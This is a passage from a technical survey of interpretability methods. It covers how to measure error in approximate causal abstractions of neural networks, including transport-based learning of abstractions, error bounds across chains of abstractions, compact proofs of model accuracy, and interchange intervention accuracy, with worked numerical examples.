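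Information loss is too strict for some purposes, though. Suppose a disease has two stages, and everyone under some treatment is ill, 90 percent in stage one and 10 percent in stage two. A high-level model that correctly predicts "ill" has zero consistency error, but its information loss is 0.38, because spreading "ill" evenly over the stages gives 50 percent each. Any abstraction that merges outcomes of unequal probability loses information in this way, even if it is exact. Requiring low information loss is reasonable if someone wants to feed the high-level model's answers back into the detailed model, but unnecessary if they only want the high-level answer.

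A simulation tested this with a detailed lung-cancer model and a partly specified model of smoking and health. The abstraction and the missing mechanism were chosen to minimize either consistency error or information loss. Minimizing consistency error made the proportion of patients with a health index of 1 almost identical in the two models, at 0.600 and 0.607 with smoking set to 0, and 0.797 in both with smoking set to 1. Minimizing information loss gave proportions of 0.498 and 0.413 with smoking set to 0, and 0.799 and 0.681 with smoking set to 1.

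A further test replaced part of the detailed model with the high-level one and used the result to predict car accidents, which depend on health in the detailed model. The abstraction chosen for low information loss predicted accident risk better than the one chosen for consistency. At the two settings of smoking, the detailed model gave risks of 0.679 and 0.766, the abstraction chosen for low information loss gave 0.427 and 0.680, and the one chosen for consistency gave 0.256 and 0.341. Even the better abstraction was off by 0.252 at the first setting.

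Taking the maximum over tests also has a drawback, because a test that nobody cares about can determine the score. In a second simulation, a laboratory wanted to predict how the environment affects lung cancer. Its high-level model gave risks of 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655 for three settings of the environment. Abstractions to a detailed model were compared by their largest error over a set of tests, and the one with the smallest was selected. When the set contained every test in which the manipulated variables can influence the observed ones, the detailed model gave risks of 0.194, 0.271 and 0.438 under the selected abstraction, which are too low by up to 0.28. When the set was tailored to the laboratory's question, the risks were 0.557, 0.730 and 0.806, which are too high by at most 0.18.

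### Expected error over interventions

Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, average over interventions instead of taking the maximum. Their abstraction error is

e(τ) = Σ_i q(i) · D(τ(L_i), H_ω(i))

where L_i is the distribution of low-level states under intervention i, H_ω(i) is the distribution of high-level states under the matching intervention, and D is any measure of how much two distributions differ. The weights q(i) are probabilities that the modeller chooses. They are equal by default, but a modeller can give more weight to interventions of special interest.

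If nine of ten equally weighted interventions match perfectly and the tenth is as wrong as possible, the Jensen-Shannon version of this error is 0.1, whereas taking the maximum over interventions would give 1. If the tenth intervention has weight zero, the error is 0, but the abstraction is exact only for the interventions that q includes. If reweighting gives no intervention more than k times its old weight, the error grows at most k-fold.

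Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues use this error to judge abstractions they learn from data with a method called COTA. It needs the causal graphs of both models, a list of interventions with their high-level counterparts, and samples of the outcomes. Unlike an earlier learning method by Zennaro and others, COTA doesn't need the rules of either model.

For each intervention, COTA looks for a transport plan, a table that shows how much probability to move from each low-level state to each high-level state to turn the low-level distribution into the high-level one. The more interventions two states are both compatible with, the more COTA favors moving probability between them. For example, if the interventions set smoking to 0 or 1, a low-level state with smoking at 1 fits a high-level state with smoking at 1 better than a high-level state with smoking at 0. The rules of causal inference relate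 the distributions before and after an intervention, so COTA uses a penalty to keep the plans for different interventions consistent. It then averages the plans and derives a random map τ, which gives each low-level state a probability for every high-level state.

The method doesn't minimize e(τ). The evaluation leaves out one intervention at a time, learns τ from the others, and measures the error on the one left out. This check is important because a random map has a good deal of freedom. If no intervention changed the high-level outcomes, a map that ignored the low-level state and always drew from the same distribution would have zero error, so only differences between interventions can reveal the problem.

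In one small model, smoking causes tar deposits and tar causes cancer, and the abstraction leaves out tar. The best version of COTA had a Jensen-Shannon error of 0.010 on this example, compared with 0.013 for the same transport method with independent plans and no causal penalty. The reported spreads were 0.005 and 0.002, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of the penalty. The choice of transport cost made a bigger difference. COTA's error rose to 0.087 when a simple count of differing values replaced the causal cost. In a variant of the example with only two interventions, the simple count did slightly better. The paper's explanation is that two interventions provide little information for the causal cost.

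Comparisons between methods also depend on the choice of D. On a larger lung-cancer model, the version of COTA that averages the plans had a Jensen-Shannon error of 0.287 and a Wasserstein error of 0.044. The version that averages the maps derived from the plans had a lower Jensen-Shannon error, 0.263, but a higher Wasserstein error, 0.061. On real data from battery manufacturing, replacing the causal cost with the simple one lowered the Jensen-Shannon error from 0.379 to 0.220 but left the Wasserstein error at 0.053.

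### Environments near the observed one

All these errors assume that the contexts keep the same probabilities. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis and colleagues call a probability distribution over contexts an environment, and they combine errors over environments and interventions by separate rules. In principle either rule may be a maximum, an average or something else. For learning, they take the maximum over environments and the average over interventions:

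max over (ρ_L, ρ_H) in 𝒜 of Σ_i q(i) · D(τ(L_i(ρ_L)), H_ω(i)(ρ_H))

Here ρ_L and ρ_H are the environments of the low-level and high-level models, and 𝒜 is the set of environments to guard against. Beckers and colleagues did the reverse in their probabilistic version, averaging over contexts and taking the maximum over interventions.

The set 𝒜 contains every environment within a chosen radius of the observed one. Felekis and colleagues measure the radius with the 2-Wasserstein distance. It pairs outcomes like the 1-Wasserstein distance but averages squared distances and then takes the root, so large shifts count for more. With a radius of zero, 𝒜 contains only the observed environment, as in COTA. At the other extreme, the uniform transformation of Beckers and Halpern covers all environments, and learning it from data would require samples from infinitely many of them.

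Accounting for nearby environments shows that the agreement between the coin-and-switch models depends on a fair coin. But the definition has an odd consequence, because 𝒜 combines every nearby low-level environment with every nearby high-level one. Suppose each model's coin can have any probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, the two switch positions have equal weight, and D is the 1-Wasserstein distance, with on and off a distance of 1 apart. Then D is the difference between the two lights' probabilities of being on.

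When the two models are identical and the light follows the coin in both, the worst environments give one model's coin a chance of 0.6 and the other's 0.4, and the error is 0.2 at both switch positions. If the high-level model instead reverses the light when the switch is up, the same environments give an error of 0.2 with the switch down and 0 with it up, an average of 0.1. No other pair of nearby environments gives a larger average error. The robust error is therefore higher for a perfect copy (0.2) than for a model that gets the switch's effect wrong (0.1).

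The models Felekis and colleagues study are more complex than coins, and their noise may be continuous, but a perfect copy still has a positive error if the two noise distributions shift in opposite directions. As defined, the robust error combines the faults of an abstraction with disagreements between environments that no abstraction could remove. Beckers and Halpern's condition avoids this by letting the high-level environment depend on the low-level one. Under their rule, with the best high-level coin chosen for each low-level coin, the perfect copy has an error of 0 and the other model still has an error of 0.1.

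Felekis and colleagues derive bounds that help to choose the radius from the data, along with guarantees on the worst-case error, for both Gaussian environments and environments estimated from samples. They report that their learning method, DIROCA, outperforms earlier methods when the environment shifts, and that it still performs well when the assumed causal structure or the map between interventions is wrong. The method assumes that τ is linear and that each variable has its own independent noise, added to the effect of its causes. In a trained network that runs without randomness, the hidden neurons have no noise of their own and vary only with the input, so these results don't apply directly.

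## How errors accumulate across steps and levels

People often reach a simple model in several steps, and each step can add an error. A step can be an approximation, which keeps the model's variables and changes its rules, or an abstraction, which changes the variables. Beckers and colleagues give the ideal gas law as an example. Treating gas particles as frictionless balls that collide elastically is an approximation, and replacing their kinetic energies with a temperature is an abstraction.

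An approximate abstraction can't always be split into an exact abstraction and an approximation. When it can, it makes sense to describe the network as "the algorithm plus noise", with the approximation as the noise, but the noise may be large.

### Approximating before or after abstracting

Suppose H exactly abstracts L, and the predictions of another model H′ are always within α of H's. The translated low-level state τ(L(u, i)) equals H's state, so H′ approximately abstracts L with an error of at most α.

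The result is different if the approximation comes first. Let R be the real system and L an idealised version of it, never more than α away, and let H exactly abstract L. Beckers and colleagues show that the error of H as an abstraction of R is at most k·α, where

k = max over i and u of d_H(τ(R(u, i)), τ(L(u, i))) / d_L(R(u, i), L(u, i))

Here d_L measures distances between low-level states and d_H between high-level ones, and the maximum covers only cases where R and L differ. The factor k is the most that τ stretches a difference between the two systems. The two metrics may be unrelated, so k can be any size.

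For example, suppose a neuron stores a yes-or-no fact, and τ maps positive values to true and all others to false. If the idealised neuron is at 0.01 and the real one is at −0.01, the low-level distance is 0.02, but the fact changes from true to false, so the high-level distance is 1. Then k is 50 and k·α is 1. If the idealised neuron used 1 and −1 instead, an error of 0.02 would never change the sign, and k would be 0. The same problem arises when a network's answer is its largest output neuron and the top two are nearly tied.

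The bound can also be far too high. If we add a second input on which the idealised neuron is at 1 and the real one at 3, the sign is right, but α is now 2 and k·α is 100, even though the high-level error can't exceed 1. Calculating k also requires the high-level distance in every case, and a researcher who has those distances doesn't need a bound. The result is mainly useful when the researcher can limit the stretching in advance. For example, if τ takes the average of some neurons, the average never changes by more than the neuron that changes most.

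### When no split exists

Beckers and colleagues also ask the reverse question, whether a given approximate abstraction can be split in either order. Their counterexample has three low-level variables in a chain, all with values 0 or 1. X1 copies the context, X2 copies X1, and X3 copies X2. The high-level variable Y1 is the pair (X1, X3), and Y2 is X2. An intervention must set both X1 and X3 or neither. With the context at 0, the low-level model behaves as follows.

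| Intervention | X1, X2, X3 afterwards | High-level description |
|---|---|---|
| Set X1 to 1 and X3 to 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Setting Y1 to (1, 0) makes Y2 equal to 1 |
| Set X1 to 0 and X3 to 1 | 0, 0, 1 | Setting Y1 to (0, 1) makes Y2 equal to 0 |
| Set X2 to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Setting Y2 to 0 makes Y1 equal to (0, 0) |
| Set X2 to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | Setting Y2 to 1 makes Y1 equal to (0, 1) |

In an exact high-level model, Y1 and Y2 would have to depend on each other. The definitions don't allow such cycles, so no choice of rules for Y1 and Y2 gives an exact abstraction. In an approximate one, Y1 is the context written twice, and Y2 copies the first half of Y1. This model is wrong only when someone sets X2 to a value that differs from the context, because it doesn't predict the resulting change in X3.

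The cycle arises because Y1 combines a variable that comes before X2 with one that comes after it. The same thing can happen in a network if an alignment assigns sites in layers 3 and 9 to one high-level variable and a site in layer 6 to another. Giving each site its own variable removes the cycle.

If an exact high-level model H′ exists with the same variables as H, it always agrees with the translated network. Under the same translation of contexts, the distance between H and H′ therefore equals the abstraction error of H. Beckers and colleagues show that checking a proposed H′ takes time polynomial in the number of contexts times the number of interventions, but their general method has to guess which H′ to check.

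### The algorithm plus noise

The other way to split keeps the algorithm and changes the network. Beckers and colleagues state that if τ is constructive, H exactly abstracts some low-level model L′ with the same variables as L. Their proof builds L′ by taking H's result for each context and intervention and choosing a low-level state that τ maps to that result. Variables that τ ignores keep a fixed value unless an intervention sets them.

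The theorem is missing a condition. Let A and B be 0 or 1, let the single high-level variable Y record whether they differ, and let H be the model in which they never do. Setting A alone leaves both values of Y possible, so it translates into the empty intervention, and the same is true of B. An exact L′ would therefore have to make B match A whenever A is set, and make A match B whenever B is set, which is a cycle. Yet τ is constructive, because A and B form one group. Beckers and colleagues use almost the same example, with a third variable, to show that L′ may not exist when τ is not constructive. The proof fails here because the state it picks may not contain the value that the intervention sets. The theorem does hold if each allowed intervention sets either all of a group or none of it, as interchange interventions at the aligned sites do.

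Under that condition, any network with a constructive alignment is literally "the algorithm plus noise". But the construction does not use the network's own rules, and the theorem does not bound the distance between L′ and L. The construction works for any algorithm with suitable variables, including a badly wrong one.

The three-fact network computes (o1 and o2) or o3. Suppose a researcher mistakenly hypothesizes that site S carries the whole answer. In L′, S carries the whole answer, the output copies S, and the other part of the network is stuck at "false". The real network differs from L′ at S on one of the eight inputs and in the other part on two. These differences are the network's way of computing "o1 and o2", which a correct explanation would have to include, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as noise. The claim that the network approximately fits the hypothesis is informative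 only if the researcher reports how large the deviation is and checks that it doesn't follow a pattern of its own.

### Chains of abstractions

Rischel and Weichwald argue that a good error measure should let people simplify a model step by step without going back to the original each time. They prove that their error, which uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, has this property. If M′ abstracts M with error e₁ and M″ abstracts M′ with error e₂, then M″ abstracts M with error at most e₁ + e₂.

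The proof compares M″ with M by way of M′. If we translate an intervention in M″ down to M′, run M′ and translate the outcome up, the resulting distribution is within e₂ of the one M″ predicts. If we then replace the run of M′ with a run of M, again translating down and up, the distribution over outcomes of M′ changes by at most e₁ for any single intervention on M′. Translating the outcome further up to M″ can't increase this difference, because it can only remove information about which model produced the outcome. Drawing the intervention on M′ at random can't increase it either, because a random intervention gives no more information on average than the most informative one. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most e₁ + e₂.

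Ten steps with an error of 0.03 each can therefore produce a total error of at most 0.30. Whether the total gets that high depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose a model predicts rain with a probability of 50 percent, where an error of 0.03 corresponds to a shift of about 3.5 percentage points. If all ten steps shift the prediction upward, it ends at about 82 percent, almost 0.30 from the start. If the steps alternate between up and down, the prediction ends at 50 percent and the total error is 0. The bound is 0.30 in both cases. From 34 steps on, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance.

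Rischel and Weichwald simplify a model of a room with two air conditioners in two steps, each removing one air conditioner's effect on the temperature. The steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37, within the bound of 0.42 set by their sum. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how badly one distribution predicts another, gives 0.22 and 0.39 for the two steps but 1.52 for both together. With both air conditioners at their highest setting, the detailed model gives a 39 percent chance of a temperature above 1 on a scale from 1 to 100, while the simplest model gives about 1 percent. (The paper prints 0.01 percent, which doesn't follow from the probabilities it specifies.) Rischel and Weichwald prove that with this divergence, two steps can each have an arbitrarily small error while the total error is arbitrarily large.

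Errors can be added only if they are in the same units. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, compare a model in which 12 percent of non-smokers and 62 percent of smokers get cancer with one that predicts 20 and 70 percent. They report an error of 0.077, which is the result with natural logarithms. With the base-2 logarithms that Rischel and Weichwald use, the error is 0.093.

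For errors based on a metric, such as the Wasserstein distance, the bound again includes the factor k, because a translation that increases distances also increases earlier errors. If every translation can double distances, the bound on the total error after ten steps with an error of 0.03 each is 0.03 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), or about 30.7.

The additive bound also helps when nobody has a perfect low-level model. If experiments show that a reference model is within ε of reality, then an abstraction of that model with error e is within ε + e of reality, and no further experiments are needed to establish this. The actual error may again be lower than the bound, and the abstraction may even be closer to reality than the reference model is.

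### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

When researchers use an explanation of a network to prove something about its behaviour, the bound they get can be much worse than the actual error. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of all sequences.

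Each network has one attention head, a component that sets how much each number in the sequence contributes to the output. Its weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 when the number increases by 1, and the head copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. In the proofs, they assume that every part the explanation doesn't cover takes the values that hurt accuracy most, which they call pessimal ablation. The usual test instead removes the unexplained parts or replaces them with typical values.

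Running the network on all 16.8 million sequences also proves its accuracy, but takes a lot of computation. The table shows the accuracy guaranteed by some of the proofs that need less computation, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
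| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two terms | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Use the whole explanation, with a crude bound on the path that bypasses attention | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |

The last proof guarantees a correct answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The network is the same in every row, so a low guarantee doesn't mean the network performs badly.

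A proof can lose accuracy when it bounds each term of a sum separately. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 10y and 10 − 10y, where y is 0 or 1. The sum is always 10, but adding the minimum of each term gives 0, because this lets y be 0 in one term and 1 in the other. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the part that depends only on y into the other term before taking the minimum, which requires knowing that the two terms share y.

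For many small errors, nobody knows such a relation. The table of scores that determines how much each number attends to each other number is a product of four matrices. One simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, makes up almost all of the table, so replacing the table with that pattern causes only a small error. But Gross and colleagues also simplified each of the four matrices in this way and assumed that the parts left out combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

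Worst-case assumptions can greatly overstate the total error. A hundred errors of 0.01 with independent random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but if they all have the same sign they add up to 1. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors largely cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel, and suggest estimating the typical case instead of guaranteeing a worst-case bound.

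The guarantees can still be used to grade explanations. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher when a network's attention table was closer to the single pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple explanations are when researchers have found them by other methods.

Later proofs have covered harder tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports useful guarantees for networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and on other group operations. More detailed explanations again gave better bounds. According to the same paper, the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is that people have had to write them by hand.

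In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use automated verification software to search vision models for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. They can prove that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, or for a continuous range of values in the parts outside the circuit.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verification software to language models, mainly GPT-2. They study sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features, and transcoders, which use a small number of active features to imitate one of the network's computations. For each layer, they collect the activations that arise when synonyms replace words in a sentence, and prove an upper limit on the reconstruction error throughout a region that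 contains those activations. They also search for the largest error they can find. Both the proven limit and the largest error found rise in the later layers, so the growth isn't just a weakness of the proofs. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier in mind lowered the proven limit by about 90 percent.

These limits apply to one layer at a time. To chain them, the activations that leave one block must all lie inside the region that the next block's proof covers. Otherwise, errors in one block could give the next block inputs for which its guarantee doesn't hold. Ladner and Althoff describe how to check this, but their regions are still too small, by a factor of five for the autoencoder at layer 6.

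## Interchange intervention accuracy as a graded measure

When researchers can't prove that an explanation is correct, they judge it by intervening and scoring the results. For neural networks they often report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues define IIA as a special case of a general recipe that can also produce worst-case and expected errors.

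### The recipe

The recipe takes the alignment as given, including the translations τ and ω. The researcher then chooses

1. a function Sim that compares two high-level states and returns a number,
2. a probability distribution P over the interventions that ω can translate,
3. a statistic 𝕊, such as the mean or the maximum, that turns all the comparisons into one number.

The score is

𝕊 of Sim(τ(L(i)), H(ω(i))), with i drawn from P

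The formula has no context u because an intervention can fix the input as well as an internal site. Geiger and colleagues suggest giving nonzero probability only to interventions that set every input. Otherwise the inputs' arbitrary default values would affect the score.

They call H an η-approximate abstraction of L if the score is above a cut-off η. This suits a Sim that measures similarity, but they also call Sim a distance, and their score of 4.5 for the addition example is an average distance. Read literally, the definition makes the high-level model in that example a 4-approximate abstraction, while a perfect model, which scores 0, would not qualify. For a distance, the score has to be at most η, like the α of Beckers and colleagues. For a similarity, "at least η" works better than "above η", because a perfect score of 1 is not above a cut-off of 1.

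If Sim is a metric and 𝕊 is the maximum, the score is a worst-case error, and P affects it only by determining which interventions have positive probability. If 𝕊 is the mean, the score is an expected error. If 𝕊 is the probability that the distance is at least β, the score is a tail error.

The 2019 definitions differ from these settings in two ways. Beckers and colleagues choose the translation of contexts that minimizes the error, whereas here the alignment fixes how inputs translate. They also average over contexts separately for each high-level intervention and then take the largest average. No statistic of the pooled distances can reproduce this, because pooling discards the information about which intervention produced which distance. To match their definition on this point, one applies the recipe once per high-level intervention and takes the maximum score.

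### IIA as a setting of the recipe

For IIA, Sim is 1 if the two models' outputs are the same and 0 if they differ, whatever the other variables do. The statistic is the mean, and the mean of a list of ones and zeros is the share of ones. P gives the probability of drawing each pair of base and source inputs, a choice that can change the score a great deal. For a single site S aligned with a variable A, the formula is

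IIA = Σ over b and s of P(b, s) · [N(b, S from s) = H(b, A from s)]

where the square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. N(b, S from s) is the network's output on base b when S takes the value it has on source s, translated into the algorithm's terms. H(b, A from s) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap.

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes neither S in the network nor A in the algorithm, so both run as they would without an intervention. A test that used only such pairs would therefore measure how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs. If the algorithm always gives the right answer, this is the network's accuracy on the task.

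In the three-fact network, the researcher wrongly supposes that S, which carries only o3, carries the whole answer A. All 64 pairs of base and source are equally likely, so P is 1/64 for each. The bracket is 1 for all 32 pairs in which o3 is true in the source. Of the other 32, it is 1 for the 20 in which "o1 and o2" has the same value in the base and the source. Altogether,

IIA = 32/64 + 20/64 = 13/16 ≈ 0.81

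The hypothesis is thus a 0.8-approximate abstraction but not a 0.85-approximate one. If each mismatch counts as a distance of 1, the expected distance is 3/16, or about 0.19. Taking the maximum over high-level interventions instead gives an error of 0.25, because 6 of the 24 swaps that set A to false fail (25 percent), compared with 6 of the 40 that set A to true (15 percent).

### Scoring a swap without a map between values

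No map can translate the values of S into values of A, because S is false on some inputs where A is true and on others where A is false. The calculation does not account for this.

The definition of IIA by Geiger and colleagues assumes an alignment with a map from neural values to abstract ones, so strictly it gives no value when there is no such map. The formula that researchers use in practice doesn't need one. In *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), for instance, the average runs over base and source inputs, and the algorithm receives the same inputs as the network. Each swap carries the label of its source, and the source determines the predicted output, so only the inputs and outputs need translating. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) state explicitly in *PLOT* that what they look for in a network specifies an intervention and is not a map from neural values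 to abstract ones.

The conflict appears in the score instead. Take any base and the four sources in which o3 is false. All four write the same value into S, so the network gives the same output for each. The algorithm predicts true for one of the sources and false for the other three, so at least one of the four swaps must fail, whatever the rest of the network does. Over eight bases that makes at least 8 failures, so no network in which S carries only o3 can score above 56/64, or 0.875, on this hypothesis.

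If two sources produce the same value at the site but different values of A, the network responds identically to both. A perfect score on all pairs is therefore possible only if the difference in A never affects the algorithm's output.

### What outputs leave out

IIA compares only outputs, so it doesn't need a map between internal values, but it also misses errors that don't change the output. Suppose an algorithm adds the weights of several parcels and outputs whether the total is over 10 kilograms. After a swap of one parcel's weight, the algorithm's total is 14, but the network's total at the aligned site is 17. Both output yes, so the swap counts as a success. Swapping the value at the total's site wouldn't reveal the error either, as long as the network's totals always fall on the same side of 10 as the algorithm's.

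The recipe allows a stricter test in which Sim compares the totals as well as the answers. This swap would then have an error of 3 kilograms. But this test requires translating the site's value into kilograms, so it can't be applied to a hypothesis like the one about the three-fact network. The mistake would also show up if the task were to state the total. The same IIA is stronger evidence when the network has to output a number or a month than when it only outputs yes or no.

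### Hard and soft matching

A language model assigns a number, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Chang and colleagues count a swap as a success if the token with the highest logit is the one the algorithm predicts. This is hard matching, since each swap either succeeds or fails.

Even hard matching requires deciding which outputs count as the same. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They suspected that it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. To test this, they copied part of its internal state from such a question into a plain addition problem and expected the answer 14. It sometimes answered 114. They report the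 predicted sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. They suggest that the model never needs a hundreds digit for months, so the copied state may not specify one. Whether 114 is a match depends on whether the hypothesis is about the whole sum or only its last two digits.

The simplest form of soft matching replaces the 1 or 0 of a hard match with the probability p that the network assigns to the answer the algorithm predicts. A common alternative is the cross-entropy, −log p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Another option is the logit of the predicted answer minus the highest logit among the other answers, which is positive exactly when there is a hard match.

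If there are only two possible answers, and the network gives the algorithm's predicted answer a probability of 51 percent in one swap and 49 percent in another, hard matching counts the first as a success and the second as a failure, even though the network behaved almost identically. It also treats 51 and 99 percent as equally good. Soft measures avoid both problems, but they can disagree with one another. In an invented example with ten swaps per explanation, the network gives the predicted answer a probability of 0.99 in nine swaps and 0.001 in the tenth under explanation X, and 0.51 in five swaps and 0.49 in the other five under explanation Y. X has the higher average probability (0.89 versus 0.50), but Y has a slightly better average log loss (0.693 versus 0.700, where lower is better).

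| Measure | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|
| IIA (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Mean probability of the predicted answer (higher is better) | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Mean cross-entropy in bits (lower is better) | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The two are nearly tied on cross-entropy because a single confident failure adds about 10 bits to X's loss. X is the better choice for someone who wants to know how often the algorithm predicts the network's answer, as the hard score shows. Cross-entropy is more useful to someone who worries about rare cases in which the network confidently does something the explanation excludes.

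Soft measures, unlike hard matching, also count the network's uncertainty as error in the explanation. The algorithm outputs one answer without a probability, so a network that gives that answer 80 percent probability will have a positive cross-entropy even if the algorithm correctly describes how the network reached it.

Researchers often use both. Wu and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues search for the directions in a layer that carry a variable by minimizing cross-entropy, and then report IIA. A small change to the directions usually changes no answer, so IIA provides no useful gradient for the search, but the probabilities that determine cross-entropy change smoothly. The directions with the lowest cross-entropy need not have the highest IIA, as the table shows.

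Chang and colleagues instead use soft comparisons to find sites whose effects resemble a variable's. They record how a swap at each site changes the network's output probabilities, then match these changes to those caused by swapping each variable in the algorithm. The kind of comparison affected which sites they found. In a multiple-choice task, replacing the difference in probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence gave a similar or higher IIA when the method first picked a layer and then searched within it, but a much lower IIA when it searched all layers at once.

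### Scores from three studies

In 2023, Wu and colleagues measured IIA on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model received a price range and an amount, and had to say yes if the amount was within the range and no otherwise. It was right 85 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so each agrees with the model on 85 percent of ordinary inputs, and we can't use that agreement to distinguish them. The table shows the highest IIA for each algorithm across the layers and token positions they tried.

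| What the algorithm computes on the way to the answer | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 |

Wu and colleagues accepted the first two algorithms and rejected the others. The raw scores make the rejected algorithms look better than they are, because those algorithms still scored about 0.60 when random directions replaced the learned ones. The two-boundary algorithm, which they accepted, fell from 0.83 to 0.53 at the location they checked. So the learned directions added about 0.3 for this accepted algorithm and only about 0.1 for the rejected ones.

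The IIA of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap can put the model in a better state than it reached by itself, for example if the source supplies a correct comparison where the base run made a mistake. More often the network's mistakes lower the IIA, because an algorithm that is always right can't predict them. An algorithm that made the same mistakes as Alpaca could in principle score 1. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the two-boundary algorithm still reached 0.71. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the same mechanism there and narrowly misses the right answer. The learned directions also worked in new settings, and those learned for the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51.

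Feucht and colleagues used IIA to find the layer in which Llama combines the month and the offset. If the starting month in "two months after April" is replaced with the one from "six months after October", the answer should be December. At the input to the feed-forward part of layer 18, swaps of the starting point and of the offset both scored above 95 percent for months, weekdays and hours. Right after the feed-forward part, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the score for the answer reached 100 percent. They concluded that the feed-forward part adds the two inputs.

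The same kind of test gave both the high and the low score, so the drop is hard to attribute to an easy test. But a low score is weaker evidence than a high one because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a search can miss a variable that the network represents in a highly non-linear way. The network may therefore still represent the starting month after layer 18, in a form that swapping a few directions can't isolate.

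Chang and colleagues compared methods of finding sites rather than algorithms. The full search, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a separate set of directions for every candidate site, which their method, PLOT, avoids. They tested both on the shapes task with 100 kinds of object instead of three, on a small recurrent network that adds 4-bit numbers, and on multiple-choice questions given to Google's language model Gemma-2-2B.

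| Task | IIA with PLOT | IIA with full DAS | Time with PLOT | Time with full DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of objects | 0.993 | 0.997 | 4 seconds | 184 seconds |
| Binary addition | 0.936 | 0.991 | 20 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Multiple choice | 0.861 | 0.896 | 68 minutes | 510 minutes |

The multiple-choice scores are averages over two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter printed next to it. Full DAS scored much higher than PLOT on position (0.922 against 0.764), but PLOT scored higher on the letter (0.958 against 0.870). The averages differ by only 0.035, so they don't show that each method is clearly better at finding one of the two variables.

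## Which interventions are tested and how the results are averaged

The IIA of 0.81 for the three-fact network is an average over all 64 pairs of base and source inputs, weighted equally. With the same network, hypothesis and alignment, other choices of pairs give scores as low as 0 and as high as 1.

### Same answers and different answers

The network outputs true on five of its eight inputs, the four in which o3 is true and the one in which only o1 and o2 are true. The researcher hypothesizes that site S carries the whole answer, so the output after a swap should always be the source's answer. The table groups the 64 pairs by the correct answers for the base and the source.

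| Answer for the base | Answer for the source | Pairs | Successful swaps | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 25 | 22 | 0.88 |
| false | false | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| true | false | 15 | 9 | 0.60 |
| false | true | 15 | 12 | 0.80 |

In the three failures in the first row, the source has only o1 and o2 true, and the base has o3 true with at most one of o1 and o2. The output should stay true. But the base's output was true only because of o3, and the swap sets S to false, so the network outputs false.

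The swap succeeds in 21 of 30 pairs (0.70) when the base and source answers differ, and in 31 of 34 (0.91) when they are the same. Same-answer pairs are easier because even a swap with no effect passes them, since the network then gives the base's answer, which is also the source's. The score of such a swap, called the inert baseline, is therefore 1 for same-answer pairs, 0 for different-answer pairs, and 34/64 (0.53) over all pairs. Li and colleagues measured an IIA of about 0.78 in the trained network behind this example, so an inert site could also get a large part of that score.

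One way to correct for this is to rescale the score so that an inert site gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

(IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.8125 − 0.53125) / (1 − 0.53125) = 0.60

Counting pairs gives the same result. The swaps at S succeed on 21 different-answer pairs that an inert site would fail, and fail on 3 same-answer pairs that an inert site would pass. The net gain is 18 out of a possible 30.

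The rescaled score still depends on the choice of pairs. In the next table, only the share of different-answer pairs in the test changes, while the two success rates stay at 0.70 and 0.91.

| Share of different-answer pairs | IIA | Inert baseline | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
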